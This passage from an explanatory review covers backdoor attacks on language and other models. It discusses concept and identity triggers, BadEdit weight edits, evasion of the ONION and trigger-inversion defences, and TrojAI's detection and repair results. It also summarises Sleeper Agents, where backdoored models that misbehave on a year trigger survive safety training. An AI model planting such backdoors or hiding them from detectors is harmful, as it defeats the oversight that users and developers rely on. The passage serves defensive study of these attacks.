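Here M is the poisoned model, and the sum covers N triggered test inputs x, each with a correct answer y. F scores the model's output from 0 if the attack fails to 1 if it succeeds. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label, F is 1 when the model gives that label and 0 otherwise. If the attacker accepts any wrong answer, F is 1 whenever the output differs from y. In both cases, the formula gives the usual attack success rate.

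For free text, F can be a graded score, such as how insulting a summary is. Two papers could then both report an ASR of 0.5, even if one attack made half of the summaries extremely insulting and the other made all of them moderately insulting.

Clean labels were one of the three attack routes in 2020, but Fendley and colleagues treat them as a property that an attack can have to some degree. They propose measuring it by "human label disagreement", though their formula adds up the cases in which a person would agree with the label. Clean-label attacks require more poisoned data. In one 2023 experiment they review, an attack with wrong labels needed to poison 0.145 percent of the data to succeed 90 percent of the time, while a clean-label attack needed 1.5 percent. Fendley and colleagues measure efficiency by the share of data poisoned, but Souly and colleagues' later results suggest that papers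 should also report the number of poisoned examples.

### Concept triggers and attacks without a trigger

The older kind of trigger is a fixed change to the text, such as adding the meaningless string "cf". Fendley and colleagues call this a concrete trigger. With what they call a meta-trigger, the attacker chooses a concept, and any text that fits it activates the trojan, whatever the exact words.

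The concept can be grammatical. Qi and colleagues (2021) rewrote sentences to start with a subordinate clause, so "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The concept can also be a topic, as when Chan and colleagues (2020) rewrote restaurant reviews to mention a waitress. Such triggers look natural, but ordinary users may set them off by accident.

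Concepts can also define the poison set and the behavior. An attacker might poison every question about politics, or train a model to answer as if someone had told it to "describe Joe Biden negatively". Of the 65 papers, 27 study concepts in one of these roles.

Concept triggers also get around some common defenses. ONION, the defense that the papers test most often, removes words that make a sentence less fluent. It can catch a stray "cf", but an unusual sentence structure has no single word to remove. Nearly all the attacks tested against ONION still worked. However, the review selected papers that present attacks, and researchers have an incentive to report defenses that their attacks can beat.

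An attacker may also leave the input alone. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, after the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. For example, the attacker might change only the training labels on certain texts, so that the model misbehaves on similar texts that ordinary users write. Karra and colleagues' definition requires a trigger, so it excludes these attacks.

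The difference is partly in wording. If a model misbehaves on every question about politics, the topic activates the behavior and could count as a trigger under the 2020 paper, which allows for triggers that occur naturally. The lava pattern in Ashcraft and Karra's 2021 experiment is a similar case. An attack that makes a chatbot more toxic in every conversation is a clearer exception, because nothing in the input activates the behavior.

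The review also notes that nearly all the attacks insert or replace text, and that few researchers have studied attacks that delete it. Developers routinely remove harmful or unhelpful examples from their training data, so an attacker who removed a few more might be hard to notice.

### Data, weights and architecture

The literature chapter of TrojAI's final report, dated January 2026 and posted that February, uses a simpler scheme. Reese and colleagues, who include Ashcraft and Fendley, sort backdoor attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the training data, the weights or the architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and operations). Mislabeled and correctly labeled examples, which were separate routes in 2020, now both count as data poisoning. Changing the model directly, a single route in 2020, is split into changes to the weights and changes to the architecture.

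| What the attacker does | 2020 paper | 2025 review | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds mislabeled training examples | Changed data and labels | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Adds correctly labeled training examples | Changed data with correct labels | Data poisoning with clean labels | Data poisoning |
| Tampers with the training procedure | No separate class | Model poisoning | No separate class |
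| Edits the weights of a trained model | Changed model | Closest to model poisoning | Weight poisoning |
| Alters the architecture | Changed model | No class | Architecture backdoor |

Editing weights can take very little data. BadEdit (2024), by Li and colleagues, treats part of a language model as a store of keys and values, in which one layer computes a key from the input and the next retrieves the matching value. The attacker finds the key that the trigger produces and works out a value that produces the desired output. A formula then gives the weight change that links the key to the value. With 15 clean examples and a poisoned version of each, the attack success rate was often close to 100 percent on models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, and performance on clean inputs hardly fell.

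Grimes and colleagues used similar edits to make a whole topic, such as computer science, the trigger. An attacker can therefore plant a concept trigger in any of several ways. The 2025 scheme handles this better than the other two because it describes the trigger and the deployment separately.

An architecture backdoor can hide in a component such as a pooling layer, which condenses information inside the network. TrojAI didn't test these backdoors, on the grounds that a buyer can compare the model's structure with the published design. That seems reasonable for standard networks, but if a vendor hasn't published its design, the buyer has nothing to compare the model with.

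The literature chapter also covers AI agents, which attackers can compromise through their memory, their tools or messages from other agents.

All three schemes are based mainly on laboratory work. Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in real use, so most of the incidents they describe are of other kinds. For example, attackers have uploaded models that run malicious code on the user's computer, and spammers have manipulated Gmail's spam filter to let more of their messages through. At ByteDance, an intern allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code, which is closest to what the 2025 review calls model poisoning.

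### Weight analysis and trigger inversion in the TrojAI tests

TrojAI tested large language models much less than other kinds of models. Its two detection rounds for large language models had 24 and 147 models, out of 19,264 in the whole program, while a single 2021 round on text sentiment had 2,664. The text rounds used fixed words or phrases as triggers, so they don't show how well detectors find the concept triggers in the 2025 review.

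In weight analysis, the developer takes models known to be clean or trojaned, computes features of their weights, such as averages and extreme values, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Checking another model is then very fast, but the classifier may fail on models unlike those in its training set. One linear classifier had an ROC-AUC of 0.96 on object detectors with two network designs. In a later round with three designs and more varied data, none of its settings scored above 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Trigger inversion scored 0.93 in that round.

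The units inside a network have no natural order, so two networks can do the same thing with their weights arranged differently, which makes the weights hard to compare. Sorting the weights first raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on MNIST classifiers trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 for one design in a TrojAI image round. Models in that round typically started from pretrained networks, so their weights were probably already aligned, and sorting threw away useful information about position.

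If the attacker modified a public model instead of training one from scratch, an inspector can compare it with the original. None of the three schemes makes this distinction a main category.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. It also produces a suspected trigger that people can examine, while weight analysis gives only a probability. The main drawback of inversion is that it is slow. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners would have needed an average of 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most suspicious pairs of classes and parts of the image.

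Attackers can also design trojans to evade trigger inversion. A TrojAI team at Indiana University showed this with GRASP, which changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that a gradient search is less likely to find it.

For language models, Purdue's BAIT looks for the attacker's target sentence instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible start and checks whether the model continues the same way after many unrelated prompts.

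BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC in the first language-model round. This is unlikely to be luck, but the test set had only 12 models, and the trojans were easy to find. The testers had used fixed phrases for both trigger and response, and a trojaned model given the word "mercury" would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer".

For the later round, the testers trained models to answer the question correctly and then advertise a fictional product in different words each time. This behavior should be harder to detect by searching for one fixed sentence. The final report's summary calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, which is compatible with BAIT's perfect score if real attackers would avoid fixed phrases.

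### Clean models that look trojaned

Besides the ordinary errors and adversarial patches described earlier, shortcuts that a model learns by accident can also cause false alarms. If most pictures of cows in the training data have grass in them, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Someone could exploit this much like a planted trigger. The final report calls such weaknesses "natural trojans", although "natural vulnerabilities" is the preferred term in its chapter on them because "trojan" implies intent.

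To look for them, APL researchers took each team's best detector from the first 12 rounds and picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams had misclassified. These made up 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7 percent. The researchers then compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models from the same round.

In the fourth round, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples. The misclassified models tended to have had stronger training, even though the testers had made models resistant to such examples partly to make trojans easier to tell apart. The pattern didn't appear in every round, and the researchers didn't establish what caused it or whether the misclassified models had natural vulnerabilities.

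A Purdue method called Ex-Ray tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It first finds the neurons that distinguish two classes, by looking for the smallest set whose activity can be swapped to turn either class into the other. It then finds the neurons that distinguish ordinary pictures from pictures with the suspected trigger. If the two sets overlap a lot, the trigger probably relies on a real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent. However, an attacker who chose a natural feature as the trigger might get past such a filter.

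An investigator looking for sabotage needs to separate natural weaknesses from planted ones, but a buyer deciding whether a model is safe to use may want to reject or repair it if it has either kind.

### Why removal remains unsolved

TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

The first part is the share of the attack's success that the repair eliminates, and the second is the share of the model's normal performance that remains. For a clean model, the first part counts as 1. For language models, the testers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

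Repairs worked well on image classifiers. The best method described in the final report, from SRI, scored at least 0.94. It compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, then corrects the activity if necessary. But the trojan stays in the weights, so the correction has to keep running. SRI also trained the method on models with known trojans, which a buyer may not have.

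The results for language models were much worse. On a leaderboard with entries from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66 percent of the time after its repairs. The leaderboard averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had trojans and nine were clean. A program that changed nothing would score 0 on each trojaned model and 1 on each clean one, for an average of about 0.43, only slightly below the best entry.

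Further training doesn't reliably remove a trojan either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when, for example, the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The trojans survived standard safety training. Training against the bad behavior sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the trojans.

Other trojans are easier to remove. Fendley and colleagues describe one, triggered by news headlines, that disappeared completely after training on clean examples. Four papers in their review tested fine-tuning combined with either pruning the weights or mixing in clean weights, and all four found it effective.

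The TrojAI testers could tell whether a repair had worked because they had planted the triggers themselves. A buyer usually doesn't know the trigger, so even a successful repair is hard to confirm.
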